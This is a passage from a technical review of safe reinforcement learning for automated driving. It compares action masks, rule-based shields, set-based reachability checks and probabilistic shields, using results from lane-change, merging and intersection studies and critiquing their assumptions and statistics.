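Mukadam, Cosgun and colleagues masked the actions of a deep Q-network for freeway lane changes in 2017. Kalweit and colleagues classify this design and the 2018 design by Mirchevska and colleagues as masking only at execution.

Liu, Hou and colleagues (2018) measured the effect of such a mask in *Elements of Effective Deep Reinforcement Learning towards Tactical Driving Decision Making*. Their simulated car drove on two-way streets with traffic lights and 32 other vehicles. They trained the network without a mask and added one only for the tests, reasoning that noise can trigger a bad action even in a policy that has learned to avoid it. One set of rules forbade lane changes while the car was moving slowly in the lane of its planned route. A stricter set also kept the car out of cycle lanes and the opposite lane.

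The unmasked policy completed a median of 83% of 100 test episodes across ten training runs. The milder rules raised this to 84.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The stricter rules raised it to 90% but reduced the car's speed by 1.5%. Letting the car decide more often while it stayed in its lane brought the stricter version to 90.5%. Episodes also failed if the car stood still for 40 seconds or entered an intersection from the wrong lane, so the failure rate is not a collision rate.

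The stricter rules conflicted with the training because Liu and colleagues had designed the reward to let the car briefly use the opposite lane to overtake, which their mask then forbade. The network's value estimates therefore depended on a manoeuvre the car could no longer perform, as in the counterexample, though here the benefit of the rules outweighed the loss.

Mirchevska, Pek and colleagues (2018), in *High-level decision making for safe and reasonable autonomous lane changing*, replaced such rules of thumb with formal verification. Their network received only 13 numbers describing the traffic. The shield checks actions against safe distances, starting with the highest-scored, and executes the first that passes. This selects the same action as masking all unsafe actions first, often with fewer checks. On simulated highways, the car learned to drive close to its desired speed without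 causing collisions, and it outperformed a complex rule-based program. Because the verification allows for a following car that accelerates fully, it permits few lane changes in dense traffic, which is tolerable when every lane change is optional. Later researchers tested the harder case of forced cut-ins by other cars.

### Ten laps of a simulated highway

In *Lane Change Decision-making through Deep Reinforcement Learning with Rule-based Constraints*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) used action replacement instead of a mask. Their deep Q-network chose only whether to stay in lane, move left or move right, while a rule-based controller set the speed. Before each lane change, the shield predicted the paths of the nearby cars, assuming they would keep their speed and lane. It cancelled the change if the ego vehicle would come closer than a set distance to any of them.

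The test track was a 6.9-kilometre loop with three lanes and up to 12 other cars. Wang and colleagues drove ten laps with each method.

| Method | Laps without a collision | Lane changes per lap | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random lane changes with collision avoidance | 6 of 10 | 152.6 | 44.6 mph |
| Rule-based lane changes | 6 of 10 | 8.4 | 45.2 mph |
| Deep Q-network | 2 of 10 | 37.4 | 46.2 mph |
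| Deep Q-network with rules | 8 of 10 | 8.8 | 47.0 mph |

Chance alone would rarely produce a difference as large as eight safe laps against two, but ten laps are too few to show a real improvement over the rule-based method's six. Wang and colleagues added the rules to "ensure the absolute security" of lane changes, yet the car still had a collision in two of its ten laps. With so few laps, the true share with a collision could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

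It is also unclear which part of the method the comparison tests. Wang and colleagues state that all four methods used the same low-level corrector, the component that cancels dangerous lane changes. If the plain network had it too, the difference must come from training or from some other part of the rules.

Ghimire, Roy Choudhury and Lagudu (2021), in *Lane Change Decision-Making through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the experiment with the published code and also report safety rates of 0.8 and 0.2. Their table has the same average of 8.80 lane changes per lap as the original, although their text gives an average of 10, so the repetition may add little independent evidence. They also noticed that a minor collision involving the ego vehicle could set off a series of crashes behind it. The safety rate counts such a lap the same as one with a single minor collision.

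### Masks for merging

Hu, Nakhaei and colleagues (2019), in *Interaction-aware Decision Making with Adaptive Strategies under Merging Scenarios*, applied masks in both training and testing, mainly to keep the learner from exploring obviously wrong actions. Their cars drove on fixed paths towards a merge point and decided five times per second how to change their acceleration. Hu and colleagues combined three masks. A kinematic mask limited acceleration and braking to 2 m/s², with a separate emergency action for braking at 4 m/s². A traffic-rule mask enforced speed limits of 15 or 20 m/s, which a merging car could exceed in its last 100 metres. A safety mask used the Intelligent Driver Model to cap acceleration behind the car in front.

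The trained policy completed all 100 test scenarios. Hu and colleagues gave the same safety mask to every method they compared, so this result does not show that the mask prevents collisions. A version trained in one stage instead of two succeeded in 77% of the scenarios, and the Intelligent Driver Model on its own in 80%. The methods differed partly because the mask covers the car in front on the same road and leaves the policy to avoid cars on the other road, which are the main danger in a merge. The other cars in the tests also used the learned policy, with varying cooperativeness, so they had learned to negotiate with a merging car.

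### Constrained Q-learning

Kalweit and colleagues first tested the masked target on small decision trees in which several attractive branches led through an unsafe state. They compared it with Q-learning that received a reward of minus infinity for entering such a state. The masked version needed 25% fewer samples with one misleading branch and up to 90% fewer with ten. A learner trained with penalties has to discover each unsafe state and then propagate the penalty back along the branch, which the mask makes unnecessary.

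They trained lane-change policies with rules for safety, comfort and keeping right, both in SUMO and on HighD, which contains 147 hours of overhead recordings from German highways. They report that the method outperformed penalties in the reward, masking only at execution, and Lagrangian methods, which adjust the weight of a penalty during training. A follow-up, *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints* (2020), trained a policy from demonstrations instead of rewards. On a three-lane highway in SUMO, the policy imitated the overtaking of a demonstrator trained without the keep-right rule, while obeying that rule and the safety constraints.

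Kalweit and colleagues also wanted rules about longer periods, such as fewer than two lane changes in 10 seconds, or no lane change unless it gains at least 0.25 m/s over the next 10 seconds. Checking one action cannot settle these, because the answer depends on what the policy does next. They therefore trained a second set of estimates, J, for the total cost c over the next h decisions:

J₁(s, a) = c, and Jₕ(s, a) = c + Jₕ₋₁(s′, best permitted action in s′).

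The mask removes an action if its estimated J exceeds a limit. Since the sum ends after a fixed number of steps, it needs no discount factor, and a designer can write the limit in ordinary units such as lane changes per 10 seconds. Kalweit and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the method finds the best policy that obeys the rules. But in the deep version, a neural network learns to estimate J and can be wrong. That may be acceptable for a comfort rule, but a safety rule would then depend on a learned estimate, when the shield was meant to check learned components.

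### Fewer actions do not always speed up learning

Masks can serve purposes other than safety. Delavari and colleagues trained a car in CARLA to choose among pairs of steering and throttle values. Their dynamic mask permitted only steering values within 0.2 of the current one, on a scale from −0.5 to 0.5, to rule out jerky or impossible movements. It did not account for other vehicles. They compared it with the full set of actions, with a fixed set of five steering values, and with relative steering, in which the policy chooses a change to the current steering value. The last column below gives their success rates as the number of drives completed.

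| Action set | Training steps to reach the target reward | Test drives completed |
|---|---|---|
| Full, 22 actions | 1.88 million | 35 of 55 |
| Dynamic mask | 2.75 million | 35 of 55 |
| Fixed, 10 actions | 1.41 million | 35 of 55 |
| Relative, 10 actions | 1.02 million | 43 of 55 |

The dynamic mask learned more slowly than the full set and completed no more drives. It succeeded on every straight route, compared with half for the full set, but on only 25% of drives with one turn, compared with 75%. The 55 drives were five repetitions of 11 routes with a policy that makes no random choices, so they amount to fewer than 55 independent tests. A likely reason the results differ from those of Kalweit and colleagues' trees is that their mask gave the learner information about where the bad outcomes were, whereas this one only limited how quickly the steering could change.

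### Danger that builds up over several decisions

A rule that checks one decision at a time can permit every step leading to a crash. Suppose the ego vehicle approaches stationary traffic at 25 m/s with a mask that requires a time to collision of at least 2 seconds. The mask lets the vehicle keep its speed until the gap is 50 metres. Stopping from that speed at 6 m/s² takes 52 metres, so by the time the mask forces the vehicle to slow down, it can no longer stop in time. The RSS formula avoids this problem because it includes the stopping distance.

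Liu and colleagues describe another difficulty with lane changes. The command "right" refers to the next lane until the car crosses the lane marking, and then to the lane beyond it. A mask that checks the command halfway through may therefore check the wrong lane. To avoid this, they issued the command once and then sent empty commands while the lower-level planner completed the manoeuvre. They acknowledge that this can delay or prevent a reaction to a critical event. The mask has no decisions to filter during that time, so any emergency response has to come from the planner.

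### Continuous steering and throttle

Masking removes unsafe actions from a finite list, which continuous controls do not provide. A designer can divide the controls into a grid, as Delavari and colleagues did, or test only the action that the policy proposes.

Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Rule-Guided Distributional Soft Actor–Critic Algorithm for Safe Lane-Changing*, used the second approach for slow, dense traffic in CARLA. Their filter projects the ego vehicle and its neighbours forward at constant speed and rejects the proposed steering and throttle if the vehicles would overlap or come too close. Adding the filter raised the success rate from 86.1% to 88.5% for ordinary lane changes and from 77.4% to 79.5% for merges. These gains of about two points could be due to chance, given ten trials of 100 episodes each.

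In a separate test, success with the filter fell from 88.2% when 20% of the other drivers were aggressive to 71.5% at 40% and 27.5% at 70%. The aggressive drivers closed the gap when they detected the lane change, so the assumption of constant speed failed during the manoeuvre. Some failures may have been harmless, because waiting too long also counted as failure. A standard learning method without the filter did worse still, at 10.3%, but it also lacked the other training improvements.

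### When the mask forbids everything

In the highway scene, the RSS mask left only "slower". If it also forbade slowing down in front of a close follower, as the mask by He and colleagues does, a van 10 metres behind would rule out that action too, and every score would be minus infinity. Common numerical software breaks such ties by returning the first entry, which is "left" in highway-env, so the agent would choose "left" even though the mask forbids it. The learning target would also be unusable, because it depends on the highest permitted value, which would be minus infinity.

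The simplest remedy is to exempt one action from the check. Wang and colleagues' shield falls back on staying in the lane, and the mask by He and colleagues always allows "keep speed". This ensures that the program always has an action to choose, but the exempt action is not checked for safety. Another option is a separate fallback. Delavari and colleagues cite a design by Krasowski, Wang and Althoff in which adaptive cruise control takes over when no safe action remains. In either case, the learning target should use the value of the action the car will actually take in that state. Otherwise, the network's value estimates will again rely on actions that are unavailable.

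It would be better to keep the car out of such states, as the game-based shields of Alshiekh and colleagues do. In traffic, that requires a bound on where every other car could be a few seconds later.

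## Checking a manoeuvre against where other cars could go

A rule that checks only the current gap can allow a lane change that becomes unsafe before it ends. Suppose the car in the left lane of the highway scene were 60 metres behind the ego vehicle, just over the 59 metres that RSS requires with braking at 6 m/s². If its driver accelerates at 3 m/s² during a three-second lane change, the gap shrinks to about 32 metres, while the required distance grows to almost 120 metres because the car has reached 39 m/s.

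A shield has to compare the ego vehicle's whole planned path with the positions of the other cars at each moment along it. It can either predict each car's most likely movement and add a margin for error, or use set-based prediction, which computes every position a car could reach under stated limits.

### The likeliest movement plus a margin

*Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles* (Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura, 2019) uses predictions of where other cars will go to mask the actions of a deep Q-network, which controls a car turning at a junction without signs. The ego vehicle starts from a standstill, and the network chooses between waiting and setting off at 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 m/s². For each acceleration, the shield computes the ego vehicle's position at every time step until the turn is complete. It assumes that the other cars keep their present speed and surrounds each of them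 with a margin. The margin starts at 2 metres, to allow for detection error, and widens as the prediction reaches further ahead. Isele and colleagues fitted this widening to measured prediction errors, aiming for six standard deviations. If the ego vehicle's region overlaps another car's at any step, the shield removes that acceleration. If no acceleration remains, the ego vehicle waits, which is harmless because it is already standing at the junction.

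The check is fast because it assumes one course of movement per car, so its running time grows only in proportion to the number of cars and time steps. If it tried every combination of actions by every car, the time would grow exponentially with the length of the prediction.

The researchers trained two networks in SUMO, each on 20,000 simulated turns. They rewarded one for its distance from the nearest car and penalised the other whenever another car had to brake. They recorded no collisions in training. Early on, the distance network often passed within 10 metres of another car, and once within 4, but such close passes had largely disappeared after about 7,000 turns. In 1,000 test trials, each network did better than the other at its own goal. The distance reward favours the middle of a gap, while the braking penalty favours the front, where the car behind has most room. A rule-based car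 with wider margins did much worse than the distance network, so learning still helped among the actions the mask allowed.

Isele and colleagues also ran the distance network on a real car turning left at a T-junction in Mountain View, California, but they give no figures for those drives.

### What the margin guarantees

Their guarantee comes from Chebyshev's inequality. For any distribution, the probability of a deviation of at least k standard deviations is at most 1/k². They use it instead of the normal distribution because the largest deviation along a whole path is not normally distributed. They then halve the bound to 1/(2k²), since only errors towards the ego vehicle are dangerous. (This requires errors in both directions to be equally likely.)

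In their example, the predicted position of another car has a standard deviation of 5 metres. Deliberate control by its driver accounts for 4 metres and random noise for 3, which fits because 4² + 3² = 5². The margin is three standard deviations, or 15 metres. Isele and colleagues also assume that the driver wants to avoid a crash and moves away by two standard deviations of control, or 8 metres. Noise would have to overcome all 23 metres, about 7.6 times its own standard deviation, so the bound is

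1 / (2 × 7.6²) ≈ 0.87%,

just under 1% per vehicle. The bounds for several vehicles add up, to nearly 9% for ten.

The real probability may be far lower, because Chebyshev's inequality has to hold for the worst possible distribution. But 0.87% is a weak guarantee. If a car made ten such turns a day, each past one other vehicle, about 30 of those vehicles a year could leave their margins without violating the bound.

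The bound also depends heavily on the other driver's help. If the driver does nothing, noise has to overcome only the 15-metre margin, and the bound rises to 2%. If the driver moves 8 metres the wrong way, for instance by speeding up, only 7 metres of margin remain and the bound is about 9%. Isele and colleagues explicitly assume that other drivers are not adversarial. The aggressive drivers in the tests by Cui and colleagues would violate this assumption.

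### Every position another car could reach

Pek, Koschi and Althoff point out in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles* that a plan checked against a single predicted movement is safe only if the other car makes that movement. Their framework checks each plan against all movements of other cars that are physically possible and legal.

*Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (Koschi and Althoff, 2020) describes how to compute these movements. From a car's measured position and speed, including the measurement error, the program computes the area the car could cover if its acceleration in any direction stayed below 8 m/s². It then computes more areas from other limits: the car does not reverse, stays in lanes for its direction of travel, exceeds the speed limit by at most 20%, and does not merge directly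 in front of the ego vehicle. Each area contains every allowed movement, so their overlap does too. The program computes areas for whole time intervals because checking only separate instants could miss a collision between them.

The areas grow quickly. If only its acceleration is limited, a car can be 4 metres ahead of or behind its expected position after one second, 16 metres after two, and 36 metres after three. Pek and colleagues note that over long periods the areas can block the whole road. A set-based shield therefore checks only a short plan, but requires it to end in an "invariably safe state", which the ego vehicle can keep safe indefinitely, such as a standstill or following another car at a safe distance.

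### The fallback plan and the proof by induction

Each plan combines the policy's proposed action for the next fraction of a second with a fail-safe manoeuvre, usually braking, that then brings the car to a safe state. The shield accepts the plan only if both parts avoid every area the other cars could occupy, and it stores the last plan that passed.

In the highway scene, "left" fails this check. During a two-second lane change, the car behind would gain 10 metres on the ego vehicle at its present speed and could gain another 16 by accelerating at 8 m/s². The total of 26 metres is more than the 15-metre gap. "Keep speed" passes if both the ego vehicle and the lorry can brake at 8 m/s². The ego vehicle would travel 12.5 metres in the next half second and another 39 while stopping. The lorry, 40 metres ahead, would need 30 metres to stop, so the ego vehicle would halt 19 metres behind it.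 The RSS mask ruled out "keep speed" because its calculation used a braking rate of only 6 m/s² for the ego vehicle.

The proof that the car stays safe is by induction:

1. The car starts with a verified plan.
2. While it drives the first part, the shield tries to verify a new plan that begins where this part ends. If the new plan passes, the car adopts it.
3. If no new plan passes in time, the car carries out the fail-safe part of the old plan. This is still safe whatever the other cars have done since, because the old check covered all their allowed movements.
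4. If the car reaches the end of the fail-safe part, it is in a state that it can keep safe until a new plan passes.

The car therefore always has a verified plan, however bad the policy's proposals are. Koschi and Althoff tried this with a BMW in a car park, using a conventional planner that ignored pedestrians. When a pedestrian blocked the path, no new plan passed the shield's check, and the car stopped by following its stored plan. A few seconds later the pedestrian walked away, and a new plan passed.

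The proof makes several assumptions:

- Other road users stay within the assumed physical limits and traffic rules.
- The sensors register every relevant road user, with errors no larger than the assumed bounds.
- The ego vehicle follows its plan within a known error and can brake as hard as the plan requires.
- The car has a verified plan at the start. A shield switched on in the middle of an emergency has no fallback.
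- The final state really does remain safe. A car that has stopped on a highway relies on the drivers behind it to stop too.

Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, call the resulting property legal safety, meaning that the car never causes an accident as long as other road users obey traffic rules.

Koschi and Althoff measured how often real road users break the first assumption, in four test drives of 17 km each in and near Munich. Of 90,779 motor vehicles, 0.03% exceeded the acceleration limit and 0.21% the speed allowance. Of the pedestrians, 6.9% exceeded their acceleration limit of 1 m/s². Most apparent violations of the limits and rules came from measurement errors or an incomplete model of the surroundings, but some were real. When a road user exceeds a limit, the program relaxes it for that road user,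 but the plan the car is already following relies on the old limit.

### Lane changes among recorded highway traffic

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction*, Krasowski, Wang and Althoff use set-based prediction to mask a learned policy's actions. The policy chooses to move left, move right or stay in its lane. For each choice, a planner generates paths of up to 2.7 seconds and adds full braking at the end. The mask permits the action if at least one of these paths is safe. If no action passes, a verified adaptive cruise control takes over.

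The traffic came from the HighD highway recordings. Krasowski and colleagues removed one car from each roughly 12-second recording and gave the ego vehicle that car's starting point and destination. They trained a plain network and one with a memory of earlier observations, both with an algorithm that adjusts the policy directly instead of estimating Q-values.

| Network | Shield | Collisions caused by the ego vehicle | Destination reached |
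|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | No | 0.8% | 97.1% |
| Plain | Yes | 0% | 75.4% |
| With memory | No | 1.3% | 95.0% |
| With memory | Yes | 0% | 87.5% |

The shield prevented all collisions caused by the ego vehicle, but far more drives missed their destination with it than had crashed without it. Krasowski and colleagues explain that in dense traffic, the predicted areas where other cars could go leave little free space. Average speeds stayed close to those of the human drivers.

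Part of the loss came from training with the shield. When the researchers trained both networks without it and added it only for the tests, the car reached its destination in 87% of drives. Training with the shield had therefore lowered the plain network's success rate by about 12 points. When they instead trained the networks with the shield and removed it for the tests, the networks collided in 23% and 27% of drives, because their training had included no dangerous situations.

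The shield assumed that all cars can brake at 11.5 m/s², which is cautious for the car ahead but optimistic for the ego vehicle. At 30 m/s, a car that can brake at only 8 m/s² needs 17 metres more to stop than the shield allows for.

The checks were also slow. Krasowski and colleagues write that the shield made training 16 times slower, but their average time per training step was 5.46 seconds with the shield and 0.112 seconds without it, a difference of almost 50 times.

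### Urban junctions

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets* (Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff) adds a check for crossing paths in city traffic. The shield finds the zone where another car's possible routes cross the ego vehicle's lane and computes the earliest moment that car could arrive there. The ego vehicle must be out of the zone from that moment on, even if it has to carry out its fail-safe manoeuvre. It either brakes fully or, if the ego vehicle is already crossing, accelerates fully out of the junction and then brakes.

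They used about 5,000 scenarios from inD, a set of overhead recordings from Aachen, Germany, and tested on 30% of the scenarios. The table gives the share of test drives that reached the destination, then the share in which the ego vehicle caused a collision.

| Checks | Bendplatz | Frankenburg | Heckstraße |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9% / 4.1% | 44.4% / 7.2% | 75.0% / 1.4% |
| Lane only | 75.8% / 1.9% | 54.6% / 4.6% | 71.2% / 2.4% |
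| Junction only | 43.3% / 4.5% | 30.4% / 4.9% | 51.7% / 2.4% |
| Both | 29.9% / 0% | 25.3% / 0% | 28.8% / 0% |

Only both checks together removed all collisions, but the ego vehicle then completed fewer than a third of its drives. The lane check on its own raised the completion rate by about 10 percentage points at two of the junctions. The junction check caused most of the drop, because it keeps the ego vehicle waiting as long as another car could arrive in time to collide with it. Krasowski and colleagues expect that including more traffic rules would help, because the shield could then ignore cars that have to give way.

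Even these results come from a simplified city. The researchers removed all pedestrians and cyclists, and they left out a fourth junction because the shielded car mostly just stopped there. They also dropped scenarios that began in an unsafe state or in which a car suddenly appeared close to the ego vehicle.

### Which shields give a guarantee

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis*, Wang and Althoff classified earlier designs by what they guarantee. Their table includes 15 action masks and action replacements for policies that choose from a finite list of actions.

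| Guarantee | Designs | Basis or objection |
|---|---|---|
| For unlimited time | 4 | Prediction from physical limits and traffic rules |
| Depends on the model of the car or traffic | 2 | The model must be accurate, or the proof covers simplified dynamics |
| With a certain probability | 3 | Likeliest behaviour, or no explicit prediction |
| None | 6 | For example, a fixed gap, constant speed, or a learned prediction that may be wrong |

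One of the six designs without a guarantee used RSS to brake at an intersection, much like the shield of Zhang and colleagues. Wang and Althoff object that braking there is not always safe, presumably because the car may stop in another car's path. The four designs with the strongest guarantee include one by Mirchevska and colleagues and both of Krasowski's. Althoff co-wrote the papers on these three, so Wang and Althoff are partly grading their own group's work, although their objections to the other designs are specific enough to check. Even a guarantee for "unlimited time" holds only under the assumptions of its proof.

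None of the six earlier designs in the table guaranteed safety beyond the planned period for continuous steering and acceleration. Wang and Althoff's shield does. The policy proposes a whole trajectory, and the shield replaces it with the closest one that avoids every predicted area for two seconds and ends in an invariably safe state. They also give an example of why the areas need to include lane changes. A simpler prediction, which assumed every car ahead would brake as hard as possible, was adequate 0.4 seconds ahead, but after one second it had missed a car changing lanes.

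One experiment tested the shield alone by feeding it random actions in 2,816 highway scenarios of 40 seconds each. This is a demanding test because the policy contributes nothing to safety. The ego vehicle caused no collisions. It reached its destination in 24% of the scenarios and ran out of time in 47%. Another 18% started in a state from which the shield found no safe plan, and 11.5% ended when another car hit the ego vehicle. A policy then trained with the shield never caused a collision or left the road during training, and it learned much faster than an unshielded one.

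However, Wang and Althoff's software was not yet fast enough for a car. One check took 473 milliseconds on average, but the shield was supposed to produce a new plan every 400 milliseconds.

### Small corrections over a short horizon

In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis*, Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues (2022) also look for the closest safe action, but they begin with the ego vehicle's own possible movements. The shield computes a formula for everywhere the car could go, leaving the control inputs as variables. Where this region overlaps an area that another car could occupy, the shield can work out from the formula which inputs lead there and rule them out. It then picks the remaining input closest to the policy's.

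In a test on 2,000 CommonRoad scenarios, the shield reduced a trained policy's collisions from 10 to 0 and raised the number of drives that reached their destination from 1,907 (95.35%) to 1,925 (96.25%). At most ten of the 18 additional successes can be drives that previously ended in a crash, so the corrections must also have helped in drives that failed for other reasons. Finding the closest safe input took 0.043 seconds on average, and merging similar constraints reduced this to 0.035.

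Unlike the shield that Krasowski and colleagues tested, this one did not lead to fewer completed drives, probably for two reasons. It adjusts an action slightly instead of removing a whole manoeuvre, as a mask would, and it looks only 0.8 seconds ahead, so the predicted areas stay small. The short horizon also weakens the safety guarantee. A car at 30 m/s covers 24 metres in 0.8 seconds but needs 56 metres to stop at 8 m/s², so a plan can pass the check and still end where a crash is unavoidable. Kochdumper and colleagues acknowledge that the basic shield guarantees safety only for the planned period, and they suggest adding a fail-safe planner or requiring every plan to end in a safe state.

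They also ran the shield on a model racing car about half a metre long, driving at up to 0.5 m/s. The car hit an obstacle without the shield, but drove around it and reached its goal when the shield was on. The test included real sensor errors but no other traffic.

### Recorded traffic cannot react

The cars from HighD and inD replay their recorded movements as if the removed car were still there, so a car behind does not brake when the ego vehicle slows down, and no car makes room for it to merge. This explains many of the crashes in Wang and Althoff's test with random actions, since a real driver would usually have braked.

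Both studies by Krasowski and colleagues therefore leave out collisions that the ego vehicle did not cause, such as those from behind, so the 0% in these tables means that the ego vehicle was never at fault. This is reasonable when a replayed car hits the ego vehicle only because it cannot brake. But it also hides crashes that the shield's own abrupt braking might provoke, like the rear collisions that occurred with the RSS safeguard in the study by Cao and colleagues.

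The recordings also rarely include the worst cases that set-based prediction guards against. Ordinary drivers seldom brake as hard as they can, and a replayed driver never speeds up to block a lane change. A shield with a much less cautious prediction might have done equally well. But replayed drivers also cannot give way to the ego vehicle, as real drivers sometimes do, so the completion rates may be too low. Krasowski and colleagues suggest using a traffic simulator, in which other cars can respond to the ego vehicle, at least to some extent.

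*Reachability-Based Confidence-Aware Probabilistic Collision Detection in Highway Driving* describes a two-stage check intended to reduce the caution. The method first checks formally whether two vehicles could collide. It predicts the other car's movement and estimates the probability of a collision only if the formal check cannot rule one out.

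## Probabilistic shields for crossing intersections

A worst-case shield can keep a car waiting at an intersection without traffic lights for as long as there is traffic. Suppose the ego vehicle has to cover 15 metres to clear the crossing road. Accelerating from a standstill at 2 m/s², it needs 3.9 seconds. In that time, a car approaching at 8 m/s covers 31 metres at a steady speed, but 53 metres if it accelerates at 3 m/s². A worst-case shield assumes that the other car will accelerate, so it holds the ego vehicle back whenever another car is within 53 metres, which is nearly always the case on a busy street. The junction check by Krasowski and colleagues left many drives unfinished for this reason.

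Few drivers accelerate towards a car that is pulling out in front of them. A probabilistic shield accounts for this by computing the probability of each outcome, including unlikely ones. It allows an action only if the probability of a safe outcome exceeds a risk threshold λ. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) uses this reasoning to justify a probabilistic shield in automated valet parking, where pedestrians are the main danger.

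### No collision until the goal is reached

The most detailed study of such a shield at an intersection is by Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving*. Their ego vehicle turns left across the path of another car and a pedestrian. They wrote the safety requirement in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events:

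¬collision U goal

The sign ¬ means "not" and U means "until", so the formula reads "no collision until the goal is reached". The goal is a point 20 metres past the intersection. Bouton and colleagues set λ to 0.9999, which is meant to limit failures to one crossing in 10,000.

The shield computes probabilities from a model of how the pedestrian and the other car move. The pedestrian may use any of three crosswalks and walks at 1 m/s on average. At each time step, the model randomly adds 1 m/s, subtracts 1 m/s, or leaves the speed unchanged. The other car comes from the left or the right and either turns or goes straight. It yields to the pedestrian, gives way when turning left, and otherwise follows the Intelligent Driver Model, with a random change of up to 1 m/s² in its acceleration. If no car or pedestrian is present, one appears at the edge of the scene with a probability of 0.7 per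 time step. The ego vehicle can brake at 4 or 2 m/s², keep its speed, or accelerate at 2 m/s². The model assumes that the ego vehicle always has everyone's position and future route, which would not hold with hidden cars or faulty sensors.

Positions and speeds vary continuously, so Bouton and colleagues divided them into a grid with steps of 2 metres and 2 m/s (1 m/s for the pedestrian). This gives 204 possible states for the ego vehicle, 793 for the other car and 145 for the pedestrian. For a situation between grid points, the shield takes a weighted average of the values at the neighbouring points. This averaging introduces an error, which Bouton and colleagues suggest compensating for with a stricter threshold, though they give no figure for it.

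### Computing the safety of each action

For every state s and action a, the shield needs P(s, a), the highest achievable probability of reaching the goal without a collision after taking a. The calculation resembles the Bellman equation for Q-values, without rewards or a discount factor:

P(s, a) = average of [ max P(s′, a′) ]

The average is weighted by the probabilities of the possible next states. The value is fixed at 1 for the goal and 0 for a collision. Value iteration starts all other values at 0 and applies the equation to every state repeatedly until the values stop changing.

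The shield then allows the actions with P(s, a) > λ, and a deep Q-network chooses among them both during and after training. If no action passes, the car takes the one with the highest P, which is the safest action according to the model.

A small example with invented numbers shows how this works. The ego vehicle is at the stop line and chooses once a second between "go" and "wait". If it goes while another car is near, it crosses safely with a probability of 0.995. If the road is clear, the probability is 0.99995. After each second of waiting, the road is clear with a probability of one half. Waiting therefore has the same value in both situations, and value iteration finds it like this:

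| Round | Go, car near | Go, road clear | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.995 | 0.99995 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.995 | 0.99995 | 0.99748 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 0.99995 | 0.99871 |
| 8 | 0.995 | 0.99995 | 0.99991 |
| Limit | 0.995 | 0.99995 | 0.99995 |

In round 2, the value of waiting is the average of 0.995 and 0.99995, because the car could go next whether or not the other car was still near. From round 3 on, the calculation also includes the option of waiting again if the other car is still near, so the value rises towards that of a clear road.

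With λ = 0.99 and a car nearby, the shield allows both actions, so a policy rewarded for speed will choose "go" and crash in one of every 200 such crossings. With λ = 0.9999, the shield allows only "wait" until the road clears. Waiting takes two seconds on average and cuts the risk to one in 20,000. With λ = 0.99999, the shield blocks both actions whether or not the road is clear, and the fallback makes every decision.

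The shield never forbids waiting in this example, even though a car that waits forever violates the formula by never reaching the goal. P(s, wait) is calculated on the assumption that the car will go at the best later moment, which it can still do after every second of waiting. The incentive to set off therefore has to come from the reward.

### Ten thousand simulated crossings

Bouton and colleagues compared the shielded policy with three others. The rule-based driver behaved much like the other cars in the simulation. The plain learner had the same kind of network without a shield, and a penalty for collisions. The random driver picked any action the shield allowed, as a test of the shield itself. These are the results of 10,000 simulations:

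| Scenario | Driver | Collisions | Average steps to cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | Rule-based | 0.05% | 41.83 |
| | Plain learner | 0.63% | 22.71 |
| | Random, shielded | 0% | 77.06 |
| | Learner, shielded | 0% | 17.24 |
| Car | Rule-based | 2.18% | 26.62 |
| | Plain learner | 0.2% | 14.8 |
| | Random, shielded | 0% | 76.28 |
| | Learner, shielded | 0% | 22.44 |
| Car and pedestrian | Rule-based | 3.62% | 42.05 |
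| | Plain learner | 0.96% | 22.16 |
| | Random, shielded | 0% | 87.30 |
| | Learner, shielded | 0% | 28.47 |

The shielded learner was safer and faster than the rule-based driver in all three scenarios. It took about 50% longer than the plain learner to cross when there was another car, and 28% longer with a car and a pedestrian. These delays are modest compared with the many unfinished drives under Krasowski and colleagues' shield, although the recorded traffic in their tests could not react to the ego vehicle.

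With only a pedestrian, the shielded learner was also faster, taking 17 steps compared with the plain learner's 23. This is probably because the collision penalty can keep the plain learner unnecessarily cautious. The shielded learner rarely incurs the penalty, so its network only has to learn to cross quickly.

The penalty was also hard to set. Bouton and colleagues tried values from 1 to 5, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. They report 1.5 as the safest value at which the car still crossed faster than the random driver. At 5, the car stayed where it was. No combination of penalties gave the plain learner the shielded learner's mix of speed and safety. In the scenario with a car and a pedestrian, the shielded learner also had no collisions during its million steps of training.

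A full model of all three road users would have about 23 million states, so Bouton and colleagues built the shield in that scenario from two smaller problems, one with only the car (162,000 states) and one with only the pedestrian (30,000). The shield allowed the actions that passed the checks from both problems. If none did, the ego vehicle braked hard, which they describe as always safe in this setting.

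The shortcut of checking each road user separately weakens the guarantee, because each calculation assumes that the ego vehicle will later do whatever is safest with respect to that road user alone. The vehicle may have to clear the junction quickly to avoid a car but stop for a pedestrian on the far crosswalk. An action can therefore pass both checks even though no single way of continuing is safe enough for both road users.

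The simulated traffic also followed the same rules as the shield's model, apart from the grid and how the car and pedestrian influence each other. The results therefore show that the calculation works when the model is right. Bouton and colleagues add that collisions might appear in a longer test, and 10,000 runs are too few to confirm a probability of 0.9999.

### The car can spend the allowed risk again

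Restricting the agent to allowed actions does not transfer the guarantee to the trained policy, although Bouton and colleagues write that it does. P(s, a) is the probability of success if the car takes action a now and the safest action at every later decision. The trained policy instead takes the allowed action with the highest Q-value, which is often faster and riskier. At the next decision, the shield recalculates P(s, a) without counting the risk the car has already taken, so the policy can use the full risk allowance again.

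With λ = 0.9999, each decision may add a risk of 0.0001. Over 100 decisions, the total can reach

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1%,

a hundred times the intended limit.

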